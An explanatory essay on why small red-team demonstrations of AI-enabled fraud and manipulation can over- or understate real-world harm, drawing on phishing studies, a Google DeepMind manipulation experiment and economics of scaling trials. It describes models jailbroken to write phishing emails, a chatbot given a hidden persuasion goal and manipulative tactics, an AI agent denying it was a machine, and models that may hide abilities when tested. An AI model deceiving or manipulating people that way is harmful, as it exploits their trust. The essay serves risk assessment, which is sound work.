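# When small red-team demonstrations mispredict the real-world scale of AI harms

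## Small demonstrations and harm at scale

Red-teaming means testing a system by playing its attacker. The term comes from war games in which American "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team", and computer-security specialists borrowed it for staged break-ins. In AI it usually means trying to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as a scam message or a fake news story. But people often use the word for any test of what a model can do, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

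A demonstration is a small test showing that an AI system can produce a harmful effect on people or targets under chosen conditions. Harm at scale is the total harm in a population over a stated period once the system is in ordinary use. Policymakers and developers care about harm at scale, but their evidence comes mostly from demonstrations. Estimating harm at scale from a demonstration requires several numbers that the demonstration does not supply, and those numbers can make the estimate much higher or lower.

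### Four kinds of demonstration

In the simplest demonstration, a tester persuades a model to produce a harmful output, such as a phishing email (a message that imitates a trusted sender to obtain money or passwords), and keeps the transcript. This proves that the model can write such a message and that its safeguards failed at least once, but not how often they fail. CSET calls the result of red-teaming a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and points out that a failed attack does not prove the absence of a weakness. The number of successes also depends heavily on the testers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six public exercises and found no agreed scope or standard of success. Crowdsourced testers with limited time kept returning to topics where harmful output was easy to produce, so more complicated attacks could go untested.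 The organisers of one exercise released all 38,961 of their attacks, but these transcripts do not show how often real users would try the same thing.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It lets researchers compare models on equal terms, and a high score is decent evidence that a capability exists. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a benchmark only partly indicates how often attackers will use the capability and doesn't measure how much damage they will do with it. Their example is phishing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models could already write good phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name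 service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. Their inference is plausible but weakly supported, since complaints are a poor measure of the number of attacks, and they acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tools.

Experiments on human subjects come closer to measuring harm, because they record what people do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over, and the rest chatted with a version also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.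 The researchers then recorded changes of belief and small acts, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In the public-policy studies, the version instructed to manipulate did so in 30.3% of its responses, against 8.8% for the version without those instructions. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced, though both beat the cards on several measures. Judging the danger by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts would therefore have given the wrong answer. On health, the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a belief people already leaned towards. An experiment like this can establish that an AI system caused an effect and measure its size, for those participants in that setup.

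A simulated campaign tests a whole operation. An AI agent might choose targets, write to them, answer their replies and ask for money, with software standing in for the victims, or it might attack a closed computer network built for the test. This is useful because most real attacks involve several steps, and testing only one can mislead. If every step has to work, the chance of overall success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Five steps at 90% each give a 59% chance overall. Making one of them certain to succeed raises that only to 66%, and if any step has only a 10% chance, the whole operation's chance cannot exceed 10%.

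In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use results from a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network as the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but warn that the results don't directly estimate how often criminals would succeed. Simulations of persuasion and fraud are weakest in their stand-ins for real people. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real people. A simulated campaign can show that the steps work together and which step fails most often, but it can't show whether anyone would run the campaign or how many times.

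### The harm equation

A short formula keeps track of what is missing:

harm = N × r × s × L

N is the number of attempts in the period, such as messages sent. The reach, r, is the share of intended targets who receive the message and engage with it. The success rate, s, is the share of those people on whom the attempt works. L is the average loss per success, in money or any other consistent unit.

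Risk analysts in many industries multiply factors like these. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success. Splitting their probability of success into r and s separates delivery from persuasion, which matters here because most experiments on people skip delivery. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that AI companies' safety policies limit what models can do, which is only the source of a risk, and do not measure the risk itself.

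Most demonstrations measure only s. In the Google DeepMind studies, the researchers chose N when they recruited. Reach was complete by design, since participants who chatted with the model had to exchange at least five messages with it, and in the public-policy studies they could not leave the browser window. American participants in those studies could give away at most a $3 bonus, and researchers cannot ethically inflict a serious loss, so L was only a token amount. The studies could estimate the success rate well, relative to the cards.

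The total is also not quite the right quantity. Some of the harm would have happened anyway, because fraudsters and propagandists managed without AI for a long time. Counterfactual harm is the harm with the AI system minus the harm that would have occurred without it, which makes it a difference between two products:

counterfactual harm = (N₁ × r₁ × s₁ × L₁) − (N₀ × r₀ × s₀ × L₀)

The subscript 1 marks the world with the system and 0 the world without it. The idea has roots in philosophy. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the most widely accepted definition of harm, which compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been had the agent not acted. The paper generalises this to a comparison with any chosen default. The choice of default can determine how much harm is counted. A new model that writes scams exactly as well as a free one already available adds a good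 deal of harm compared with a world without AI, and perhaps none compared with last month. Companies do not always specify the default. Anterola and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks specifies a comparison "without generative AI", while OpenAI's thresholds specify none.

An accurate demonstration can suggest that harm will rise when it will actually fall, as in this invented example. Fraudsters send one million messages a year. Five per cent reach someone who engages, 1% of those people pay, and each loses $400, so the harm is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $400 = $200,000. The fraudsters switch to an AI system that doubles the success rate to 2%, as a demonstration had found. Email providers respond by tightening their filters against all unsolicited mail, so reach drops to 2%, and going back to the old messages would not restore it. The harm is now 1,000,000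 × 0.02 × 0.02 × $400 = $160,000, so counterfactual harm is minus $40,000. Multiplying the relative changes in attempts (1), reach (0.4), success (2) and loss (1) gives 0.8, the same fall of a fifth.

A small demonstration can just as easily understate harm. Suppose a fraud works on one engaged person in 20,000. A test on 1,000 volunteers would find no victim about 95 times in 100, and the testers might reasonably report that the model had failed. But suppose AI makes messages so cheap that senders go from 200 million a year to 2 billion, while the success rate, s, stays the same. With a reach of 10% and an average loss of $5,000, the harm rises from $5 million to 2,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.00005 × $5,000 = $50 million, so the counterfactual harm is $45 million.

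Estimates for cybercrime suggest that such shifts in the other factors occur in practice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, splitting N into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes. No single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine, and in some scenarios one factor fell while the total rose. With the AI of late 2025, phishing showed the largest increase over the no-AI baseline. However, these figures are judgements, mostly made by a language model playing the part of various security experts. In the one scenario where human experts also gave estimates, theirs were much higher, in places more than ten times as high. The study supports looking at every factor, but it is poor evidence for any particular value.

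### Carrying a result elsewhere

Even a well-measured s may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, treatments, outcomes and settings other than those tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies these four dimensions to AI experiments and recommends that studies state their population, task, comparison and period along with the effect size.

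The Google DeepMind studies raise questions on each dimension:

- **People.** The participants came from crowd-working platforms. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so country alone can change the answer.
- **Treatments.** The treatment was one model with particular instructions. Criminals can rewrite the instructions, and developers replace models every few months.
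- **Outcomes.** Moving a slider or giving up part of a small bonus stands in for losing savings or changing a vote.
- **Settings.** Participants chatted in a single sitting on a research platform, with no spam filter, bank or sceptical relative in the way.

Researchers can repair some of these gaps afterwards. If a sample contains a few older people, researchers can give their results more weight to match the population. Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that stayed the same throughout the test, such as the absence of a spam filter. The direction of an effect tends to carry over more easily than its size, but estimating harm requires knowing the size. Effects usually shrink when social programmes expand, which economists who study this call a voltage drop.

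Other obstacles lie outside the experiment. A base rate is how common something is in the population before considering the test result, such as the number of suitable victims or of frauds criminals already attempt. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these figures are poor for AI-enabled fraud, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet. Heterogeneity, meaning differences between people in exposure, susceptibility or loss, matters because multiplying averages gives the right total only when the factors are unrelated across people. If the people who answer strangers' messages are also the easiest to fool, using averages in the harm equation underestimates the harm.

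Defender adaptation means any change that targets, platforms, banks, developers or governments make in response to an attack, like the tightened filters in the first example. A general-equilibrium effect is a change in prices, competition, behaviour or trust that appears only when many actors use a technique at once. For example, one AI-written charity appeal may raise a lot of money, but ten thousand would compete for the same donors and may put some people off giving at all.

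Persuasion research shows a gap between the laboratory and ordinary life. Bengio and colleagues found many experiments in which AI changed people's minds, but as of February 2026 they found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world, or more effective there than human manipulation. They suggest that distributing content often costs more than making it, that people outside a laboratory have more to lose by being wrong, and that competing views dilute any one message. They also caution that evaluations can err in either direction. The table gives the likely direction of error for common features of a test, other things being equal. The errors multiply as the factors do, so a tenfold overestimate of reach can cancel out a tenfold underestimate of attempts.

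| Feature of the test | Projected harm tends to be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Participants must read or reply | Too high | Most real targets never engage |
| No competing messages or advice | Too high | Other sources dilute the effect |
| Mistakes cost participants little | Too high | People guard real savings more carefully |
| No filters, banks or moderators | Too high | Defenders stop some attempts |
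| No comparison with existing methods | Too high | Some of the harm would happen anyway |
| Testers have little time | Too low | They settle for easy attacks |
| Weak instructions or an outdated model | Too low | Attackers can improve on both |
| Small sample, rare success | Usually too low | Most such tests record no victims |
| Attempts held at the old level | Too low | Cheap automation can raise N |
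| The model recognises the test | Too low | It may hide a dangerous ability |
| Participants differ from likely targets | Either | Targets may be more or less susceptible |
| Software stands in for people | Either | Simulated replies differ from real ones |
| A substitute outcome, such as stated belief | Either | Its link to actual loss is uncertain |
| Only one step of an attack | Either | Other steps may block it, or gain more from AI |

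## What happens when other small trials are scaled up

Social programmes that do well in small trials have often done worse when expanded. Early Head Start, an American programme of home visits for families with young children, improved school readiness in careful trials. When the programme grew, visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on the children, and more families dropped out. After a trial of smaller school classes showed promising results, Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes. Average class size fell from 26 to 25, and test scores did not improve.

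Such voltage drops are common, so anyone projecting harm from an AI demonstration can reasonably start by expecting the measured success rate to fall at scale. But effects shrink for several reasons, some of which don't apply to criminals or propagandists.

### Why effects shrink

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, group the threats under weak statistical inference, unrepresentative people and unrepresentative situations. Their model compares the average effect across a whole population with the effect that a researcher measures on one participant. Leaving out costs, and with simplified symbols, the difference is:

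change at scale = (f₁ − f₀) × T − X − e

T is the part of the effect that everyone shares. The multiplier f, which is f₀ in the trial and f₁ at full scale, depends on how well the organisers deliver the treatment and on how the people who receive it affect one another and their neighbours. X is how much more strongly the participant responds than the average person, and e is the error in the estimate. Suppose a trial measures an effect of 10 points, of which 6 are the shared effect, 3 come from an unusually responsive participant and 1 is luck. If delivery at full scale is 80% as good, the change is (0.8 − 1) × 6 − 3 − 1 = −5.2, which leaves an effect of 4.8 points.

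Participants in small trials tend to benefit more from a treatment than the wider population would, even when researchers are honest. People who expect to benefit are easier and cheaper to recruit, and they are more likely to stay until the end. Journals and governments also reward large effects, which gives researchers a reason to look for responsive participants. For example, early studies of fortified salt found that it reduced anaemia, but a later study in a broader population found no effect, possibly because researchers had sought out adolescent women for the early studies.

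The situation also changes when a trial is scaled up. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind point out in *What Can We Learn From Experiments?* that graduate students often run academic trials, and that they work hard for little money and care about following the protocol. A national programme has to hire ordinary staff at market wages. Trial participants also follow instructions unusually well, partly because researchers supervise them and partly because they have few other options. Someone who has agreed to chat with a model for a study is in much the same position as these participants.

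### False positives and inflated first results

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. This does not make a significant finding 95% likely to be true. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues borrow a formula from Maniadis and colleagues (2014) for the probability that it is:

probability true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

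The prior is the share of tested ideas that really work, and power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that exists. With a prior of 0.10, power of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the share of positive findings that are true is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 work and the trials detect 80 of them. The other 900 do nothing, but 45 of them still test positive, so 45 of the 125 positive findings are false.

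If a second independent trial of the same quality also succeeds, the probability that the idea is true rises from 0.64 to 0.97, just above the 0.95 that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues want governments to require. A more surprising idea, with a prior of 0.01, has a probability of only 0.14 after one positive trial and needs two successful replications to pass 0.95.

Competition between researchers makes a reported effect less likely to be real. Suppose ten teams independently test the same idea and the public hears only that at least one of them found an effect. If the idea is false, at least one team will still find an effect 40% of the time. With the original prior of 0.10, the probability that the idea is true is then only about 0.22.

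The first published estimate also tends to be too large when the effect is real. For example, if a message raises a success rate by 2 percentage points, and a small trial has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2 points, only estimates above about 3.9 points are statistically significant. If researchers publish only those, the average published estimate is 5 points, two and a half times the true effect. A trial with sixteen times as many participants has a standard error of half a point. Nearly all estimates from trials that size would be significant, so leaving out the rest hardly changes the average. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

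### Nudges: mostly selective reporting

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, that leaves people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. Hundreds of academic papers have tested nudges, and governments have set up teams to use them. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the records of every trial run by two such teams in the United States. Most of these trials had never appeared in a paper. They kept 126 randomised trials with comparable designs, covering 241 nudges and over 23 million people, and compared them with 26 trials from academic journals, covering 74 nudges and 505,337 people.

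The average nudge raised take-up (the share of people who, for example, got a vaccine or joined a savings plan) by 8.7 percentage points in the trials published in journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials. The effect in ordinary conditions divided by the effect in the experiment, which can be called the field ratio, is 0.16 here.

Much of this gap existed before any trial was scaled up, because trials that found large effects were more likely to be published. The median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group, against 10,006 in the government trials, so the journal trials could reliably detect only large effects. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result was ten times less likely to be published, either because a journal rejected it or because the researchers never wrote it up. Correcting for this lowers the journal average to 3.9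 points, which accounts for roughly 60 to 70% of the gap, but the corrected average is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.9. The share also depends on modelling choices, since an earlier draft (DellaVigna and Linos 2020) concluded that selective publication could explain the whole gap.

Most of the remainder comes from differences between the nudges. Those in the journals more often involved personal contact or a redesigned choice, while government teams relied on letters and emails. The government trials did not repeat the academic ones, so 0.16 does not measure how much any particular nudge weakened.

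DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to guess the average effect in the government trials. The median academic researcher guessed 4.0 points and the median practitioner 1.95. Practitioners apparently guessed more accurately because they had experience with routine trials, while academics relied on the published literature. An AI evaluator who knows mainly striking demonstrations may overestimate real-world harms in the same way.

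### Energy reports: the best sites came first

The company Opower sends households letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from all 111 randomised trials of the letters that began before February 2013, covering 8.6 million households. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101, a field ratio of 0.74. Selective publication cannot explain this drop, because the paper includes every trial from that period.

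The first ten sites included 508,000 households across the country, and Allcott had detailed information about them. Even with this much data, and after adjusting for differences such as income, house size and electric heating, the predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, depending on the method. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. Predictions for individual sites showed no correlation with the actual savings there.

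The early sites were unusual in ways that made the letters work better. Electricity companies in richer and more environmentalist areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Within an area, companies often began with the heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and added lighter users later. Allcott could attribute just under a third of the decline over time to recorded characteristics of the companies and their areas. The original academic proof of concept had an even more favourable setting. Researchers delivered notices by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times larger than those at Opower's first ten sites.

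All 111 of Opower's trials were randomised, and most were very large. They measured the effect accurately in places that did not represent the rest of the country. A demonstration on thousands of crowd workers could have the same problem, however precise its result.

### Kenyan teachers: who runs the programme

In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effect of hiring extra teachers depended on which organisation managed them. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, who could lose their jobs if they performed badly. Bold and colleagues randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. World Vision, a charity, managed an extra contract teacher at each school in one group, the Kenyan government did so in another, and the third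 group got no extra teacher. The contracts were identical. The trial ran for 17 months from June 2010, while the government was hiring 18,000 contract teachers nationwide.

Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by 0.02 in the government's, a gain indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest political and administrative reasons. The national teachers' union fought the wider programme and demanded permanent jobs, so teachers in the government group may have stopped believing that their contracts depended on performance. These teachers also waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays improved less.

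The contrast is not secure, because it depends on adjusting for pupils' earlier scores, and the government's schools happened to start with higher scores. Without the adjustment, the effects are 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government, and the difference is not significant. Bold and colleagues have good reasons for preferring the adjusted figures, including checks that found no fault in the randomisation. Still, the trial's field ratio is 0.11 with the adjustment and 0.81 without it.

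The results of an AI trial may also depend on who operates the system. A professional red team may get more out of a model than the average fraudster would, just as the charity got more out of its teachers than the government did.

### Effects that grow

In the model of Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, f₁ can also be larger than f₀. A mobile phone is more useful when more people have one, so a trial that gave phones to a few scattered villagers would underestimate the benefit of giving them to everyone. Growth can also reduce the benefit, through competition or higher prices. An investment scam could become more effective as it grows if early victims recommend it to friends or fill its chat group with enthusiastic messages.

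An intervention can also affect the comparison group. In a preschool programme that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe, children who did not attend could gain more than half a standard deviation in cognitive tests from having neighbours who did, so comparing the two groups understated the programme's effect. A trial of an AI-written false rumour could understate its effect in the same way. Suppose 12% of people who see the rumour come to believe it, against 8% of a comparison group. If 3 of those 8 percentage points come from people who heard the rumour from someone in the first group, the measured effect is 4 points when the real one is 7.

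The full model also subtracts costs from the effect. A charity sending a few hundred appeals might stuff the envelopes by hand, but one sending a million can buy a machine and pay wholesale prices. Similarly, most of the expense of an automated fraud operation is in building it, and each further message costs little. Its profit per message could rise even as its success rate fell, giving the fraudsters a reason to send more.

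### How attacks differ from policies

Among red-team demonstrations, experiments on people most resemble policy trials. The false-positive formula applies when testers report that AI messages fool significantly more people than human-written ones. It doesn't apply to a transcript in which a model writes a convincing scam, because the transcript itself proves that the model can write one.

Attackers choose their targets and keep improving their methods, and both work against a voltage drop. A fraudster can stop at the people who respond well, whereas a government usually wants its programme to reach everyone eligible, including people who respond weakly. Allcott argues that starting with the most responsive customers was sensible for Opower's clients because it gave them the most for their money, and the same logic holds for crime. The effect of the letters ranged from 0.50% to 2.63% across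 the 111 sites, averaging 1.31%. Someone free to work only at the best site could have expected up to twice the average effect, though perhaps somewhat less because luck probably helped put that site at the top.

A criminal who can pick out susceptible people may therefore do better than a test on ordinary volunteers suggested. But the criminal needs a way to find such people, and the success rate will fall, as Opower's did, once the operation grows beyond them. A test on people chosen for their vulnerability would still exaggerate what a mass mailing could do.

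Continual improvement has an even clearer effect. The largest gains in the Kenyan trial, 0.4 standard deviations, came from paying contract teachers more and training parents' committees to oversee them. Few schools tried that combination, so the figure is uncertain, and the government did not adopt the combination nationally. A gang that found one script worked several times better than its others would almost certainly use it. DellaVigna and Linos think their average of 1.4 points probably understates what nudges can do, partly because an organisation can keep the best version from each trial and build on it. Criminals can do this every day by comparing how much money each version brings in.

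Red-teamers' habit of reporting their best attack is harder to judge. Suppose they try 20 scam scripts on 50 volunteers each, and every script really fools 10% of people. The best one will appear to fool about 18.5% on average, through luck alone. Trying it on new volunteers would bring the expected figure back to 10%. But if some scripts really are better than others, the best one is the right one to study, because criminals will copy it, and the average of all 20 would understate the danger. DellaVigna and Linos could not separate lucky results from good ideas in the published nudge trials. Red-teamers can do so fairly easily by testing the winning script again on new participants and reporting both results and the number of scripts they tried.

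Models also change within months, which has no close parallel in the policy trials. Kenyan contract teachers in 2011 were much like those of 2010, but by the time anyone acts on an AI demonstration, the model it tested may be obsolete. A newer model may be more persuasive, or the developer may have blocked the method that worked. An old result can therefore underestimate what current models can do and overestimate how easily people can get them to do it, and we can't learn from the economics of scaling which error is larger.

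Voltage drops are commonly caused by staff drifting away from the original plan as a programme grows, so Al-Ubaydli and colleagues advise programme designers to use technology wherever they can. Software largely removes this problem, because the millionth copy of a model follows its instructions about as well as the first. The people giving the instructions will still vary in skill, and banks and platforms may resist a large campaign as the union resisted the Kenyan reform.

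### Why there is no standard discount

It would be convenient to take the average field ratio from studies like these and multiply every demonstration by it. The ratios vary too much, and for reasons that are too different:

| Comparison | Small or early trials | Wider use | Field ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges, as published | 8.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.16 |
| Nudges, corrected for selective publication | 3.9 points | 1.4 points | 0.36 |
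| Opower, first ten sites and next 101 | 1.7% | 1.26% | 0.74 |
| Kenya, adjusted for earlier scores | 0.184 SD | 0.021 SD | 0.11 |
| Kenya, unadjusted | 0.153 SD | 0.124 SD | 0.81 |

The nudge trials show why a single discount would not suit every AI demonstration. A ratio of 0.16 might suit a small, striking AI experiment that came to public attention because it worked. The Google DeepMind manipulation studies were large and reported their weak results along with their strong ones, so multiplying their estimates by 0.16 would correct for a bias that they mostly lack. Even the ratio of 0.36 partly reflects the difference between personal contact and letters, which may have no counterpart in a test of chatbots. It makes more sense to identify which causes of shrinkage are present in a given demonstration and adjust for those. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) takes this approach for nudges. It uses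 123 trials and large experiments on COVID-19 vaccination to look for systematic reasons, such as people's existing motivation, why a nudge works in one setting and fails in another.

A discount of this kind also applies to only part of the harm equation. Field ratios from policy trials measure the effect on each person the programme covers. In a fraud, that corresponds to the success rate, s, or at most to reach and success together. The ratios don't measure how many attempts criminals will make. If the success rate in ordinary use is 0.16 times the demonstrated rate, but cheap automation raises the number of attempts tenfold, the harm is still 1.6 times what the demonstrated rate would imply at the old number of attempts.

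## Checking the outcome, the comparison and the sample

A success rate from a demonstration is hard to use without knowing what the researchers counted as success, what they compared it with, how many people they tested and how long they followed them. "AI fooled half its targets" might mean only that 14 of 26 students clicked a link. Lowering that rate to reflect real-world conditions would still not produce an estimate of stolen money.

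### Phishing emails to students

In 2024 Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people, mostly students. The models they used are now obsolete, but the design is still instructive. They recruited people through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card. Participants gave their university and field of study and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing, or that they would record clicks. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email:

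- **Ordinary spam.** The researchers took spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs let it through. The final version mentioned a research seminar.
- **Human expert.** Specialists wrote a single email inviting students from any field to apply for research jobs, and everyone in the group received it.
- **Automated AI.** Software searched the web for information about each person, wrote an email to match and sent it.
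- **AI with human help.** The same software did the work, but a person could correct its mistakes.

The study measured only whether people clicked the link. The click rates were 11.5% (3 of 26 people) for ordinary spam, 54.2% (13 of 24) for the expert email, 53.8% (14 of 26) for automated AI and 56.0% (14 of 25) for AI with human help.

In groups this small, one more click changes the rate by about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small groups and rare outcomes. For the spam group it gives a range from −0.7% to 23.8%, and a click rate can't be negative. Wilson's method avoids this:

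interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For the spam group, p = 3/26 = 0.115, so the interval is (0.189 ± 0.143) / 1.148, or 4% to 29%. The interval for the automated AI emails is 35% to 71%.

### Two comparisons, two questions

The comparison of 54% with 12% shows that a relevant, carefully written email gets more clicks than recycled spam. The difference is 42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 61, so chance is unlikely to explain it even with groups this small. AI alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the human experts got the same click rate without it. This suggests that the emails worked because they offered students something they might want.

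The comparison of 54% with 54% tests whether software can replace the expert. The observed difference is almost zero, but its 95% interval runs from about 26 percentage points in the expert's favour to 26 in the software's. Heiding and colleagues describe the two as performing on par. The data are consistent with that, but also with either one being much better than the other. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would require about 770 people per group.

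The right comparison for estimating counterfactual harm depends on what the targets would have received without AI. Suppose a gang has 10,000 addresses. Without AI, it has a suitable expert email for 500 of them, all students at one university, and sends ordinary spam to the rest. At the study's rates, this produces 500 × 0.54 + 9,500 × 0.12 = 1,410 clicks. If it sends AI emails to everyone, it gets 5,400. All of the increase comes from people who would otherwise have received spam. A gang that already had good emails for all its targets would gain no clicks, though it would save labour. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand, while the software did it for about four cents. That saving could add harm only by increasing the number of attempts, N.

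There was no group with an older AI model, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to release a new one.

### From a click to stolen money

After a click, the victim still has to enter a password or card number, the criminal has to use it, and the payment has to go through before any money is lost. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how many clicks lead to money, so for their economic calculations they used rates from legitimate online marketing of 0.6% at the low end, 2.35% in the middle and 7.9% at the high end. They assumed a payoff of $136 per victim.

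At those rates, 1,000 automated emails with a 53.8% click rate would produce 538 clicks and between 3 and 43 victims, who would pay a total of about $440 to $5,800. The click rate is uncertain by a factor of roughly two (35% to 71%), while the share of clickers who pay is uncertain by a factor of thirteen, and the borrowed rates may not apply to crime at all. Recruiting more students would reduce only the uncertainty about the click rate.

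The click rate also depends on the denominator. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity, defined as clicking or claiming the gift card within a week. The researchers suggest that some people may not have checked their email. If so, the click rate among those who saw the message was higher, and some of the failures belong in the harm equation's reach term, r, rather than its success rate, s. But dividing the 44 clicks by the 60 active participants gives 73%, which overestimates that rate, because everyone who clicked counted as active, while people who read the email but neither clicked nor claimed the gift card did not.

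### The Reuters test on older volunteers

In 2025 Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters on a test with older people. According to the Reuters report, also published in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report recruiting 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sending each of them one to three emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, with a 95% interval of 6% to 18%.

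The test had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so the result cannot show whether AI made the phishing more effective. Reuters did offer a benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send fake phishing emails to their own employees. Of those emails, 5.8% succeeded. The test's 11% is not directly comparable because it is a rate per person, and most of the volunteers received several emails. The researchers sent 268 emails in all, and 12 succeeded, which is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. Per email, then, the AI phishing did no better than the benchmark. Even this comparison is loose, since office workers and retired volunteers differ in many ways.

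Errors in the setup can make the result too high or too low. Reuters acknowledges that picking the most persuasive emails may have raised the click rate, although a criminal gang would do the same. Heiding and Lermen think the true danger could be higher, because the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them cautious. A confidence interval doesn't cover errors like these, because it measures only the chance variation in who took part.

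The results provide very little information about how the chatbots compare. Meta's model got 8 clicks from 91 emails, a rate of 9%, while ChatGPT got none from 33. ChatGPT's result is compatible with a true rate as high as 10%. Reuters warned readers against comparing the chatbots.

Someone who clicks on a scam email doesn't necessarily lose money. One of the people who clicked in the experiment, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told Reuters that he had given his card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, in response to an email about delivery fees. He went further than the experiment allowed, but lost nothing because his bank blocked the $200 charge.

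### A week of romance baiting

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal builds an intimate relationship by text message over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested the relationship-building stage. The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was actually an AI agent, which split its messages into bursts, added typing errors and delays, and denied being a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

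Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22. The AI partner persuaded 46% of them to install its app and the human partner 18%, or about 10 people and 4. Every participant met both partners, so whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a probability of 0.03 for a difference at least this large arising by chance. If one of the four refused the AI and the totals stayed the same, the probability rises to 0.07. The evidence that participants trusted the AI more was stronger, with a corresponding probability of 0.007 on the average of several questionnaires.

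The comparison also has flaws that a larger sample would not fix. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, so some people may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas workers in scam compounds spend months at it, often under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues therefore consider their human results a conservative estimate of what a real syndicate can do. If so, the AI's lead over actual criminals may be smaller than 28 points or may not exist.

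Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so this study, like Google DeepMind's, did not measure reach. Ten people left, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. If none of them would have installed an app, the rates for everyone enrolled would be 31% and 13%.

Installing an app is free, so the 46% figure doesn't estimate how many people would hand over money. But it does measure a stage that matters to the criminals. The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations and learned that low-level workers build the relationship, then pass the victim to senior staff, who take the money. About 87% of the workforce does the earlier work. An AI that did only that part could replace most of the labour, even if it never took money from a victim.

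| Test and group | Outcome | People or emails | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, spam | Click | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4–29% |
| Same test, human expert | Click | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35–72% |
| Same test, automated AI | Click | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35–71% |
| Same test, AI with human help | Click | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37–73% |
| Heiding and Lermen, per person | Click | 12 of 108 | 11.1% | 6–18% |
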